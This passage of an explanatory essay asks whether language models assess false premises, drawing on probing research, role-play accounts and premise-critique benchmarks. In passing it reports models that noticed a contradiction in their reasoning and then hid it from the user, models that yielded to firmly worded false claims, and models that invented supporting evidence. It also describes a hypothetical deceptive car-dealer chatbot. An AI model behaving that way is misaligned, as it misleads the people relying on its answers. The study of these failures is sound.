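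The formula holds for any hidden variable, such as whether the writer had eaten breakfast, so it can't show that a network computes the two factors separately. A network could learn to output 0.091 on one kind of page and 0.721 on another without representing 0.9 anywhere. A separate estimate is plausible because the network could reuse it. The same judgment about Edison helps to predict a trivia page, an exam answer and a quarrel on a forum, and learning it once is simpler than learning a rule for every combination of premise and genre. But only experiments can show whether networks make such an estimate.

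The z that helps prediction is whether writers of this kind believe the premise is false, which can differ from whether it is false. If everyone who wrote about Edison wrongly took him for a linguist, nobody would correct the question, and knowing the truth would not lower the loss. On well-documented subjects, what writers believe mostly matches the truth. The match is less reliable in the security exercise, where the person who wrote the instructions may be mistaken about the internet connection.

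Sutskever doesn't claim that prediction alone makes a model point out false premises. Like Shanahan, he thinks that prompting a bare model only amounts to asking it how the text would continue, and he tells Huang that a truthful assistant requires further training. He describes this second stage as communicating to the network how it should behave, not as teaching it new knowledge. In terms of the formula, this stage would move the model from the trivia page towards the column without changing the 0.9.

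### Hidden states in trained predictors

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) uses the same kind of sum to explain how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 assigns the highest probability to "Polish". The hidden variable here is the type of document. Short biographies tend to go from name to nationality to occupation, so a predictor that identifies the text as a short biography will predict the rest of it better. Xie and colleagues prove that, for a certain class of artificial texts, an ideal predictor's answers converge on the best possible ones as examples accumulate. The proof requires each example to carry enough evidence about the hidden variable to outweigh the unnatural jumps between examples, such as "German"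 followed by "Mahatma Gandhi".

To test this on real networks, they generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five hidden "concepts", each with its own rules for which tokens tend to follow which. They trained small networks on the text and then gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In one setting with 64 examples, a 4-layer network got 60% right and a 16-layer network got 85%. When all the training text came from a single concept, more examples no longer helped. Networks trained on random text also failed, as did networks given prompts from concepts that had never appeared in training. So these networks learned to infer a hidden variable when the training text varied with it, but they could infer only values that had appeared in training.

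This evidence is behavioural, because Xie and colleagues measured answers, not internal states. The networks also fell short of ideal inference, since rearranging the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

Later research is divided. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes several follow-ups that also interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, meaning that the model weighs hypotheses by how well they fit the evidence. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites a contrary finding, that large language models violate the martingale property, which Bayesian predictors must satisfy when the order of the data carries no information. For example, if a predictor gives a coin a 0.7 chance of landing heads, the average of what it would predict after seeing heads and after seeing tails, weighted 0.7 and 0.3, must also be 0.7. Otherwise, its predictions would tend to drift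 in a direction that could be known in advance. If the finding is right, these models are not exact Bayesian predictors, but they could still carry a rough estimate of whether a premise is false, and the argument about premises requires only that.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked inside the network for estimates of hidden states. One of their simpler examples is a source that emits a 0, then a 1, then a random bit, and repeats. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know which step comes next. If the first two tokens are "01", the next must be the random bit. If they are "10", the next is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next token is equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the observer knows that the token after that will be 0 only if the first two were "01".

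The observer's probabilities for the possible steps are called a belief state. After each new token x, the ideal observer updates them like this:

new belief in step s′ ∝ Σ_s (old belief in step s) × P(emit x and move to s′ | s)

The symbol ∝ means that we then rescale the results to add up to 1. A predictor that discarded the difference between "01" and "10" would predict the next token just as well but would do worse on later ones. Similarly, two replies may both be likely to begin with "The" even though only one will go on to correct the question, so training can reward a network for registering a false premise before any word depends on it.

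Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current chatbots, on artificial sources for which they could calculate the ideal belief state after every input. For a source with three hidden states, these belief states form a fractal when plotted in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activations to the triangle reproduced the fractal. It still did so when they fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. The pattern appeared gradually during training. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed to a point, so the map alone wasn't producing the fractal.

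Another source emits two random bits and then a third that depends on whether the first two match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give identical predictions for the next token. Distances between the network's internal representations closely fit the distances between the ideal belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect). Differences in next-token predictions explained the distances between representations much less well (R² = 0.31). The network was therefore keeping information that it didn't need to predict the next token.

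These sources have three to five hidden states and two or three different tokens. In natural language, a full belief state would need more dimensions than the network has, so the network would have to compress it and might lose information about whether a premise holds. Shai and colleagues found a state that varies in the right way, which is half of assessing in the functional sense, but they didn't test whether their networks use that state to update or to predict.

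Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found two indirect ways that training leads a network to compute information it doesn't need for predicting the next token. First, later predictions can use what the network computed at an earlier token, so training also shapes that earlier computation to improve them. Second, the network uses the same parameters at every position, so a computation it learns because it helps at one position also runs at others.

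They applied this to a network that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. Earlier researchers had found the state of the board in the network's activations and called it a world model. Later researchers found this world model fragile, especially for boards that allow the same next moves. According to Rofin and colleagues, training pushed the network considerably harder to represent squares that affect the next legal moves than squares that don't. If this carries over to language, a network should represent a false premise more clearly where writers object to it than where they let it pass.

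### Ideal predictors and real ones

A critic can accept all the mathematics but object that it describes an ideal predictor. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff defined one that bases its predictions on every program that could have produced the text so far, giving more weight to shorter programs. No computer can do this exactly, as Chedid (2026) explains in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*. Because real models are far from this ideal, what an ideal predictor must track may tell us little about real models.

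Sutskever's claim is comparative, however. He says that better prediction brings more understanding, and prediction has improved steadily. Williamson gives the usual formula for the loss of a model with N parameters and D tokens of training data:

L(N, D) = L∞ + A·N^(−α) + B·D^(−β)

L∞ is the part of the loss that no predictor can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from experiments. As models and datasets grow, the other two terms shrink. Once a model has learned grammar and common phrases, further improvement has to come from predicting harder tokens better, such as the hidden symbol in Hartshorne's proof.

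A sympathetic reader might find this reply only partly convincing, because the formula concerns an average over all tokens and doesn't predict when a model acquires any particular ability. Xie and colleagues' small networks show how loosely loss and ability can be related. Their 16-layer transformer had a loss of 1.33 on held-out text and answered 85% of prompts correctly, while an LSTM, an older design, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but answered 96% correctly.

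A model may also have the right estimate and use it poorly. Chedid divides a predictor's avoidable loss into the part caused by information missing from its internal representation and the part caused by the final prediction step using the information in that representation badly. A model that never detects a false premise can produce the same output as one that detects it but doesn't use that information.

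### Where a shallow cue will do

Someone who has read many detective novels may guess the murderer without following the clues, because it is so often the helpful minor character with an alibi. Training can likewise reinforce any cue that lowers the loss, including cues that don't require assessing the text. A model might treat a premise as false because it appears under a heading such as "Common misconceptions", or because "linguist" and "lightbulb" rarely occur together.

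Models also tend to learn easy regularities first. Williamson reproduces text from a small transformer at several stages of training on Shakespeare. After 1,000 steps, the model continued "To be or not" as "To be or nothing are good men". By step 2,400, the spelling, rhythm and characters' names passed for Shakespeare, though the lines still made no sense.

The invented numbers from earlier show how much a predictor gains from the harder route of assessing premises. Suppose one question in ten has a false premise. On the trivia page, a predictor that can't distinguish these questions from the rest will give every question a 0.019 chance of a correction. A predictor that can will give the flawed questions 0.10 and the sound ones 0.01, which lowers its average loss by about 0.011 per question. That is less than the gain from raising the probability of one correct token from 0.50 to 0.51. In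 the fact-checking column the gain is about 0.20, nearly twenty times as much. Training on text in which people seldom object to false premises therefore rewards a network little for detecting them, and would reward it even less if a cue already identified half of the cases.

Against this objection, small gains in prediction add up over trillions of tokens. Cues also fail on unfamiliar combinations, so a predictor that has only cues keeps incurring loss there. Cues and assessments are also harder to separate than the objection implies. The word "linguist" rarely occurs near "lightbulb" partly because of how English is used, and partly because no linguist invented the lightbulb. But this overlap helps the argument only with familiar facts. In the library problem, counting which words occur together can't show whether the two percentages conflict.

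### A simple rule that training misses

Even where no cue is good enough, training may fail to find the rule that would lower the loss. Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan demonstrate this in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* with networks that never learn the right probabilities. They distinguish this failure from a more popular complaint, that small errors accumulate during generation. If each token has a 1% chance of error, a 200-token answer contains a mistake about 87% of the time. But a network that makes such errors may still have learned nearly perfect probabilities, and another program could catch its mistakes.

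The task is to find a path from a start to a goal. The prompt names both points and lists one-way links between numbered points in random order. The links form a star, with several separate arms leading outward from the start, and the goal is at the end of one of them. For example, if the arms are 7→3→12 and 7→9→4 and the goal is 4, the correct answer is 7, 9, 4. An easy way to find this path is to trace the links backward from 4 to 9 to 7, then write the result in reverse.

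Training goes wrong as follows:

1. With teacher forcing, the network always sees the correct path so far. After 7 and 9 it has to predict 4. Only one link leaves 9, so it can copy the other end of that link and ignore the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.
2. The cheat soon predicts every point except the one right after the start, so the later points no longer teach the network anything about searching backwards.
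3. To choose between 3 and 9, the network needs the whole backward search at once. A search with one wrong step ends up at an arbitrary point, so a nearly correct method earns no more than a useless one. If each of l steps could be any of c operations, there are c^l combinations to try.
4. The network memorizes the first points in its training examples. On new graphs it picks an arm at random and follows it.

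With 200,000 training examples, the networks reached perfect accuracy on the graphs they had trained on. On new graphs of the same shape, their accuracy was about one divided by the number of arms, or 50% with two arms and 20% with five. This happened with small transformers, a larger pretrained transformer (GPT-2) and Mamba, a non-transformer network. When the researchers supplied a randomly chosen first point, most networks followed that point's arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

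Training the same networks to write the path backwards fixed the problem, so they can learn the rule. Hiding the correct path during training, so that the network had to predict every point from the prompt alone, also worked on some of the easier graphs. On most of the others, the networks couldn't even fit the training data.

The experiment contradicts the assumption that next-token training will produce a network that tracks something whenever tracking it would lower the loss. It is consistent with the claim that a good enough predictor must track what the text depends on, because a network that picks one of five arms at random is a bad predictor of the first point.

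Similarly, in a reply to the library problem that begins with "Let's solve this", only the first few words depend on whether the percentages conflict. However, comparing the percentages is a much shorter task than searching along an arm, and people sometimes work through a problem on the page before they declare it flawed. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite results showing that some otherwise unlearnable tasks become learnable when the training text spells out the intermediate steps before the answer. Their own networks fail because the training text contains no such steps before the first point.

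Sutskever's detective novel example is less straightforward than he suggests. If the detective goes through the clues before naming the murderer, a network can get the name from his explanation without solving the case. If he gives the name first, the network has to predict a single token from hundreds of pages of clues, and a nearly correct solution doesn't improve its prediction.

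## The view that the answer depends on which system and which sense are meant

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play Gus, a tour guide who believes whatever visitors tell him, and then asks Gus which linguist invented the lightbulb. The model writes, "That was Professor Edison, who spoke nine languages." The reply accepts the false premise. But a novelist who knew that Edison wasn't a linguist could write the same line, so it doesn't show whether anything in the system took the premise to be false.

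Both views so far can explain Gus. If a model only continues its context, a gullible reply is likely after a description of a gullible guide, just as a correction would be likely after a description of a pedant. If predicting text well requires assessing it, the role works like the trivia page in the last section, making a correction unlikely without changing the model's estimate that the premise is false.

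On the third view, a system can both predict tokens and assess the premise, because the two descriptions apply at different levels. Whether the model assesses the premise then depends on what we count as the model and what we mean by "assess". For example, the character Gus doesn't assess the premise, since he would accept anything he heard, but the network that produces his lines might.

### Two levels of description

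In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner coined the term "redescription fallacy" for a way of arguing that a system lacks some mental capacity. The critic describes the system's operations in less abstract terms, such as statistics or next-token prediction, and concludes that the capacity is missing. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is a collection of hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is a collection of firing neurons.

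Millière and Buckner allow that such an argument is valid if the critic also shows that a system of the kind described can't have the capacity. This is easy to show for a program that predicts each word from the previous word alone. If the sound and flawed versions of the library problem all end with the same question, the program must treat them identically, so it can't detect the conflict. But a current chatbot also predicts the next token, so that description alone can't rule out comparing the two percentages.

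Even if we also know a network's architecture and training objective, we don't know which computation training found. The architecture limits what the network could compute, and the objective determines what training rewards. The path-finding networks in the last section, for instance, had the same architecture and objective when they failed as when they succeeded. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, make a similar point about evolution. Natural selection favours reproductive success, not true beliefs, yet people track the truth in some domains because doing so helped them.

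Millière and Buckner therefore want evidence from trained models, including evidence about their internal workings. Behaviour isn't enough, because a machine could reply well just by looking up stored answers. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a machine in 1981, in which a large team of programmers had stored a good reply to everything anyone might say to it. If they had stored an objection to every flawed question, the machine would assess premises perfectly in the behavioural sense. Millière and Buckner propose treating lookup as the default explanation of a model's success and asking what evidence could refute it.

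Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue that the token-level description also leaves things unexplained. They compare a system trained to answer questions about baseball with one trained to give baking advice. Both predict the next token, so next-token prediction can't explain why the baseball system is good at naming 1970s pitchers who threw no-hitters but bad at describing how to whisk an egg. They say the explanation has to mention the network of associations between tokens that each system has learned.

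A defender of "just next-token prediction" could reply that the two systems differ because they learned from different texts, and that saying so hardly involves a higher level of description. This does explain the difference, but it helps less in explaining how the baseball system answers a question in wording it has never seen, because that requires knowing what the system learned from its texts.

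Grzankowski and colleagues also ask why we should stop at tokens when describing a language model. The computer is doing linear algebra, so one could call the model just a number cruncher. They think nobody is tempted to do so because engineers adjusted the numbers to make the program good at predicting tokens. But engineers adjust an assistant model further to make it good at answering questions, so by the same reasoning it is a question answerer too.

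Grzankowski and colleagues use two household products to explain how they understand function. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy when its manufacturer started selling it as one and improved it for play, such as by adding colours. WD-40 is a water displacer that many people use as a lubricant. There is little evidence that the company has refined it for lubricating, so it remains a water displacer. They think assistant models are like Play-Doh.

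On this argument, a base model has no function beyond predicting tokens, and an assistant model's function depends on what its training rewarded. If raters preferred agreeable replies, going along with the question about the linguist could be part of the model's function. A thing can also fail at its function, as a bad wallpaper cleaner does. So even if developers trained a model to point out false premises, we would still have to find out whether it can tell which premises are false.

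### Who accepts the premise

In the case of Gus, "the model" could mean at least four things: the base model, the assistant model, the character, or a larger system that can use tools.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known account of the difference between a base model and its characters. It calls the base model, together with the program that samples from it and the user interface, a simulator, and it calls the characters the simulator can produce simulacra. Gus can appear to have beliefs, as any character can, but the simulator has none, not even simulated ones. There is also no "true authentic voice" behind the characters, so on this account nobody behind Gus is being fooled or lying.

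Shanahan and colleagues describe a chatbot's character as a range of characters that fit the conversation so far, rather than a single part an actor has prepared. In a game of twenty questions, for example, a chatbot asked to think of an object doesn't settle on one unless it writes one down somewhere. It keeps its answers consistent with earlier ones, but if you ask it to reveal the object and then regenerate that reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, if a conversation suits both a careful guide and a gullible one, the chatbot may correct the question about the linguist in one sample and answer it in another.

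The role-play account comes with some tests. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three ways for a chatbot to say something false, and use quotation marks where the words fit only the character:

- It can make something up. Regenerating the reply then gives answers that differ widely in meaning.
- It can say something false "in good faith". A model whose training text ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup may keep saying that France are the champions. Regenerating the reply changes little.
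- It can "deliberately" deceive. Imagine a chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer. One buyer knows a car's mileage but not its age, and another knows its age but not its mileage. The dealer has to mislead the first about the age and the second about the mileage, so someone who plays both buyers in separate conversations can catch it out.

The first test for Gus is to regenerate his reply several times. If he names Edison, then Noah Webster, then somebody else, the model is making the name up. The second test is to ask the same question without giving the chatbot a role. If it now replies that Edison wasn't a linguist, it accepted the premise because of the role. If it still names Edison, it may have the facts wrong, as with the World Cup, or it may have the facts right but usually accept false premises anyway.

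The role-play account is explicitly about base models. Shanahan and colleagues say it is unclear how well it applies after reinforcement learning, and that the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, apply a similar picture to assistant models. On their account, a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and further training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. The Assistant is to the network roughly what a character is to an author. They think it is risky to attribute beliefs to the network but sensible to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to people in a novel.

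In their example, a character mistakenly says that water boils at 50°C. The character's author may know better and want the character to be wrong, may believe it too, or may be unable to write the character any better. The line may also serve some other purpose, such as sending readers a coded message in the digits. They say only the coded message would count against their account. When a chatbot miscounts the letters in "strawberry", they think the network itself probably doesn't know the answer.

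There are two serious possibilities in Gus's case. The network may register that the premise is false and write him as gullible, or it may not register this and would have written the same line for any character. Unless we can tell these apart, the account can explain nearly any mistake, since we could always attribute it to either the role or the network's lack of knowledge.

One way to tell them apart is to add a second character to Gus's scene: Nora, a historian who corrects people's mistakes. We ask the model for her next line after the flawed question about the linguist, and again after a sound question, such as which American patented a lightbulb. If she objects much more often to the flawed question, she scores well on the behavioural measure, while Gus, who accepts both, scores 0. The same parameters produce both scores. We should then say that the network can assess this premise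 in the behavioural sense, but that whether its output reveals this depends on which character is speaking.

It is less clear how separate the Assistant is from the network. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it continued them as if they came from a programming file, as a base model might, instead of writing a poem. So a model that corrects the question about the linguist in a chat window may well continue it differently without that formatting.

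Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user promises the Assistant one of two tasks, depending on a coin toss, and had the model finish the user's sentence saying how the coin landed. One task was a probability puzzle, which the model tends to prefer, and the other was a plan to poison a city's water. It wrote the result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of the test, it favoured the result that led to the preferred task, whereas the base model it came from usually gave both results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had affected what the model wrote for the user. If a trained habit of correcting people has the same effect, Gus may turn out less gullible than the user asked for.

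Marks and colleagues don't think these results settle how complete their account is. They describe a range of views on what lies behind the Assistant. At one end, the network has its own goals and uses the Assistant as a mask. At the other, the network is a neutral engine and only the characters have goals. There may also be another character in between, like an actor playing a part. If the Assistant is an actor playing Gus, it could take the premise to be false throughout, and it should say so if a user stepped out of the game and asked.

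When a system can use tools, we want to know whether it acts on a false premise. Suppose Gus can send emails, and a visitor persuades him to order a plaque for Professor Edison the linguist. The order is real even if Gus is only a role. As Shanahan and colleagues remark, someone who has sent real money to a real account won't take much comfort from learning that the chatbot was playing a character. A web search could also bring the correction into the model's context, though the model might not respond to it. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (Mao, 2026) reports a modest study, run on one laptop, in which three small models used a supposedly reliable tool that occasionally failed. The models differed in whether they treated the same failure as unusual.

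### Four standards for taking a premise to be false

The Nora test is behavioural, and Block's machine would pass it. Herrmann and Levinstein think that with language models we should look for beliefs inside the network. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks is more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they pick turns out to be true. We can't pay a language model, and the offer of money might not affect its answers anyway, but we can read and change every number in its network.

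They propose four standards for counting an internal state as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. One can turn them into tests of whether a model takes it to be false that a linguist invented the lightbulb, using a probe that reads the model's activations:

| Standard | Test | Result that would count against belief |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probe marks the claim false and is right about most other settled facts | It does little better than chance on settled facts |
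| Coherence | It marks "No linguist invented the lightbulb" true, and rewording the claim changes nothing | It marks the claim and its denial both false |
| Uniformity | The same probe works for cities and arithmetic as well as inventors | It works only for inventors |
| Use | Changing the state from "false" to "true" makes the model stop objecting | The model's replies never depend on the state |

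Accuracy is on the list because a model's true beliefs should help explain why it performs so well. But we have to check a probe on undisputed facts, where truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online or being what most Westerners believe, and the probe may be detecting one of those instead. One set of probes that Herrmann and Levinstein examined failed when "not" was added to the test sentences.

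Coherence has the advantage that we can test it without knowing the answer. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but it must be either even or odd. If the probe reads degrees of confidence, they should obey the rules of probability:

P(premise) + P(not premise) = 1

P(premise and anything else) ≤ P(premise)

The readings for a statement and its negation should add up to 1. If a model's readings were 0.1 for "A linguist invented the lightbulb" and 0.3 for "No linguist invented the lightbulb", it would be hard to say what the model believed. The same check works for situational premises, such as whether a test machine is connected to the internet. But passing the check doesn't show that a state is a belief, because a state that tracks whether most Westerners believe a statement can pass too.

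Uniformity, meaning that a network represents truth the same way across subjects, matters mainly because it helps us read the network. A network that represents truth one way for cities and another for numbers may still be tracking the truth, but a probe fitted to familiar facts won't show whether it represents an unfamiliar premise as true. Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere between a single representation of truth and a completely piecemeal one. What counts as uniform can also change as researchers find better ways of reading networks.

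They illustrate use with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day, and chooses the umbrella. If shifting its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity makes it choose the newspaper instead, that is evidence that the state functions as a belief.

This test is harder to apply to Gus because he accepts true and false premises alike. His reply may stay the same when we change the state, even if the network uses that state elsewhere. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that having more true beliefs would help both a system that aims to inform and one that aims to deceive, though the two would behave quite differently. Nora's lines would be a better place to check whether the state matters.

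A state that marks the premise "true" during Gus's scene might record what is true in the world, what is true in the story, or what Gus believes. These coincide in plain statements of fact, so a probe fitted only to such statements can't distinguish them. We would need scenes in which they differ, such as one in which Gus believes something false both in the story and in the world.

A state that met all four standards would do much more than the functional sense of assessing requires. It would still be unclear whether the model was assessing in the reason-giving sense, because Herrmann and Levinstein chose not to address how a model's beliefs should change over a conversation.

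### Whether this settles anything

One objection to appealing to levels of description is that it would count too many systems as assessors. A thermostat is a strip of metal that bends as the room cools and closes a switch, but we can also describe it at a higher level, as judging the room to be too cold. If such a description were enough to make a system an assessor, a thermostat would be one.

Rejecting the redescription fallacy doesn't commit anyone to saying that a thermostat makes judgments. A low-level description of a system doesn't rule out a capacity, but anyone who claims the capacity is there still needs evidence. Grzankowski and colleagues likewise insist that using or describing something as an X doesn't make it one, which is why WD-40 doesn't count as a lubricant. In *Large Language Models* (2023), van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that we attribute understanding to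 other people because it lets us predict what they will do without knowing the underlying mechanics. We can already predict everything a thermostat will do from its strip and switch, so attributing judgments to it adds nothing.

The objection works against the weaker senses of "assess". A thermostat responds reliably differently to cold and warm rooms, and the bend in its metal strip varies with the temperature and causes the difference. It therefore assesses whether the room is cold in both the behavioural and the functional sense. I think a defender should accept this and say that these senses are undemanding. But a thermostat has no state for "the room is cold and the window is open", and it can't apply the states it does have to cities or sums, so it fails on coherence and uniformity. If a language model did no better on those two standards, there would be little more reason to attribute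 beliefs to it than to a thermostat.

Another objection is that the position turns one question into twelve, one for each combination of four systems and three senses. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021), in *The Singleton Fallacy*, would reply that there was never just one question, because "understanding" covers several abilities. Suppose someone carrying a heavy box looks at you and calls out "Door!" If you answer "Yes, it is", you have understood the word but not what the person wants. They also point out that if grasping other people's intentions were the only test of understanding, a scripted program that books restaurant tables and sorts replies by intention would, oddly, understand more than a model that does nearly as well as people on reading tests.

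Some of the twelve questions have answers. Gus doesn't assess the premise, and an experiment with Nora could show whether the network does in the behavioural sense. The position is less helpful if people use it to avoid such experiments by crediting the network with every success and blaming a character for every failure.

Both sides could accept much of this. Shanahan wrote the best-known paper on the continuation side and also co-wrote the role-play account. Sutskever's claim is about what the network must represent, so a gullible character is not a counterexample to it. The continuation side would only have to stop inferring from the mechanism that no step checks the premise.

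The two sides could still disagree about whose verdict counts as the model's when parts of its output conflict. Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, concluded in its written reasoning that this was correct. It then began its reply by calling the sum incorrect, before retracting that and apologizing. Their best guess is that the network was trying to portray an Assistant who is knowledgeable but tends to answer "No" to simple yes-or-no questions about arithmetic, perhaps because such questions look like tricks. On that reading, the "No" belongs to a character that the network portrayed poorly. Under Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, we would instead look for a state that marks the sum as true or false and ask whether the "No" depended on it.

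## How often models, and people, reject a false premise unprompted

People can count how often a model's output objects to a premise even if they disagree about whose verdict the output expresses. The results depend heavily on whether the prompt hints that something may be wrong. They are also hard to interpret when an experiment includes only flawed questions, as many do.

### With and without an instruction to check

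The library problem illustrates Premise Critique Bench, a 2025 benchmark that measures the effect of such a hint. Li and colleagues require a response to identify and explain at least one specific flaw, so "Something seems off here" doesn't count.

The benchmark takes sound maths problems at three levels of difficulty, from school word problems to competition problems, and introduces four kinds of error:

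- A new premise contradicts an existing one, as in the library problem.
- A new statement contradicts something that follows from several premises taken together.
- A half-finished solution contains a mistake, and the model has to continue from there.
- A worked solution contains a mistake, and the model then gets a related question that doesn't concern the mistake.

Li and colleagues used 1,200 base problems, 100 for each combination of error and difficulty. Each problem comes in three variants: the sound original, the flawed version, and the flawed version with an instruction to check the premises for errors. They ran 15 models on these and had another model, o3-mini-high, grade the responses. The table gives the share of flawed problems for which each of six models produced a valid critique.

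| Model | Unprompted | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| o4-mini (reasoning) | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 38.2% | 77.9% |

On at least 70% of the flawed problems, o4-mini explained the flaw when told to look for one and didn't mention it otherwise. Its unprompted rate of 4.0% is therefore a poor measure of what it can detect. The gap may arise because the network compares a problem's conditions either way and the instruction only makes it more likely to write an objection, or because it compares them only when told to look for a flaw.

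One of Li and colleagues' examples fits the first explanation. Mariah uses a quarter of a skein of yarn, her grandmother uses half a skein, and a skein has 364 yards. According to an added line, Mariah used 182 yards, although a quarter of 364 is 91. Without that line, the answer is 273. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning returns to the conflict repeatedly, raises the possibility of a misprint, and settles on 182. Its answer to the user gives the total as 364 yards and Mariah's share as half a skein, without mentioning that the problem gave her share as a quarter. Li and colleagues observed similar cases in o3-mini and o4-mini, and suggest that this is why those models object so rarely.

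Output length also varied with the premise. On the easiest problems, o3-mini wrote 3.9 times as many tokens for flawed versions as for sound ones, and o4-mini wrote 2.4 times as many. This difference in behaviour is weak evidence that the models assessed the premise, because a pupil who never realizes that a problem is contradictory may also fill several pages with failed attempts to solve it.

Models did best on direct contradictions, where DeepSeek-V3 objected unprompted more than 55% of the time, and worst when they had to continue a flawed solution. They also did worse on harder mathematics, with DeepSeek-V3's rate falling from about 48% on the easiest problems to 29% on the hardest.

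The benchmark never pairs a sound problem with the instruction to check. A model can't score well by objecting vaguely to everything, because a valid critique must identify a real flaw. But o4-mini's 74.2% would be less impressive if the same instruction also led it to report flaws in most sound problems.

### How firmly the user puts it

Factual premises allow a finer test, because the same claim can be stated more or less firmly. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and turned each into five queries of increasing firmness. For the false claim that the Great Sphinx of Giza lies east of the Nile, the weakest query only asks whether this is true, and the strongest demands a report confirming it. A language model judged whether each response agreed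 with the claim, disagreed or stayed neutral. Its judgments matched those of human annotators well on a sample of about 400 responses.

These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning switched on:

| What the query does | Rejects false claims | Affirms true claims |
|---|---|---|
| Asks whether the claim is true | 84.0% | 80.3% |
| Mentions having heard it | 79.2% | 84.0% |
| Calls it widely accepted and asks for evidence | 76.4% | 86.1% |
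| Asks for help with an article confirming it | 70.3% | 88.9% |
| Demands a report confirming it | 58.8% | 91.4% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro could reject most of the false claims when the wording was neutral, so a lack of knowledge doesn't explain the drop to 58.8%. Firmer wording made it more likely to accept both true and false claims.

Reasoning raised overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points, depending on the model, but the reasoning models still left 26% to 42% of the false claims unchallenged. These failure rates are averages over all five kinds of query, including the neutral one that presupposes nothing, and they count a noncommittal reply as a failure. For queries phrased as demands, the rates are 37% to 70%.

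For some models, the gain from reasoning is also smaller than it looks. In Qwen 3 8B, reasoning raised the rejection of false claims from 54.7% to 67.2% but lowered the affirmation of true ones from 76.8% to 69.8%, so part of the apparent gain came from the model agreeing less often with claims in general.

Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 responses in which two reasoning models had supported a false claim. Doubt appeared in the written reasoning for 57% of them. In 43%, the model left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it made up evidence, almost always when the user had asked for an article or report. Such requests are a questionable test of assessment, since a speechwriter can also write a one-sided text without believing it. But the results show that a user can't infer from such a text that the model found its premise credible.

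### Results for newer models

Both studies tested models that now have successors. More recent figures come from BullshitBench, a test by Peter Gostev. Its second version has 100 nonsensical questions that look legitimate and use real terms from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three language models grade each response. The top grade, "clear pushback", goes to a response that identifies the question as incoherent and declines to engage with it. A response that flags some problems but still works with the premise gets a middle grade, and one that answers confidently gets the lowest.

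Arena, which publishes rankings of AI models, reports that the rate of clear pushback across 88 configurations ranged from 2% for GPT-4o-mini to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 37% and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. Anthropic's models improved quickly, from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. All of these models predict the next token, so something else must explain the difference, and Arena suspects it is their training.

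Arena also reports that more reasoning made the results worse for most model families outside Anthropic. In the presupposition study, more reasoning improved the results, perhaps because the questions differ. Reasoning gives a model more chance to recall where the Sphinx is, but with a meaningless question about contract law there may be no fact to recall, and the model can use the extra tokens to construct an answer.

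Clear pushback is a stricter standard than premise critique. A response that explained the contradiction in the library problem and then answered 15 would get the middle grade. *BullshitBench v2*, the project's own page, added results for GPT-5.5's chat version in May 2026. The model pushed back clearly on 34 of the 100 questions, flagged some problem in another 39 and accepted 27. It therefore objected to about a third of the questions if only clear pushback counts, or nearly three quarters if flagging some problem also counts.

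By spring 2026, the best model on this test rejected nonsense far more reliably than any model in Li and colleagues' study had objected to flawed maths problems unprompted. Other leading models still failed to reject much of the nonsense. The exact ranking may be unreliable because the top scorer was also one of the three graders, and the graders agreed on only about 80% of outcomes. More importantly, Arena doesn't mention including any sound questions, and without them a model that called every question incoherent would score 100%.

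### What false alarms cost

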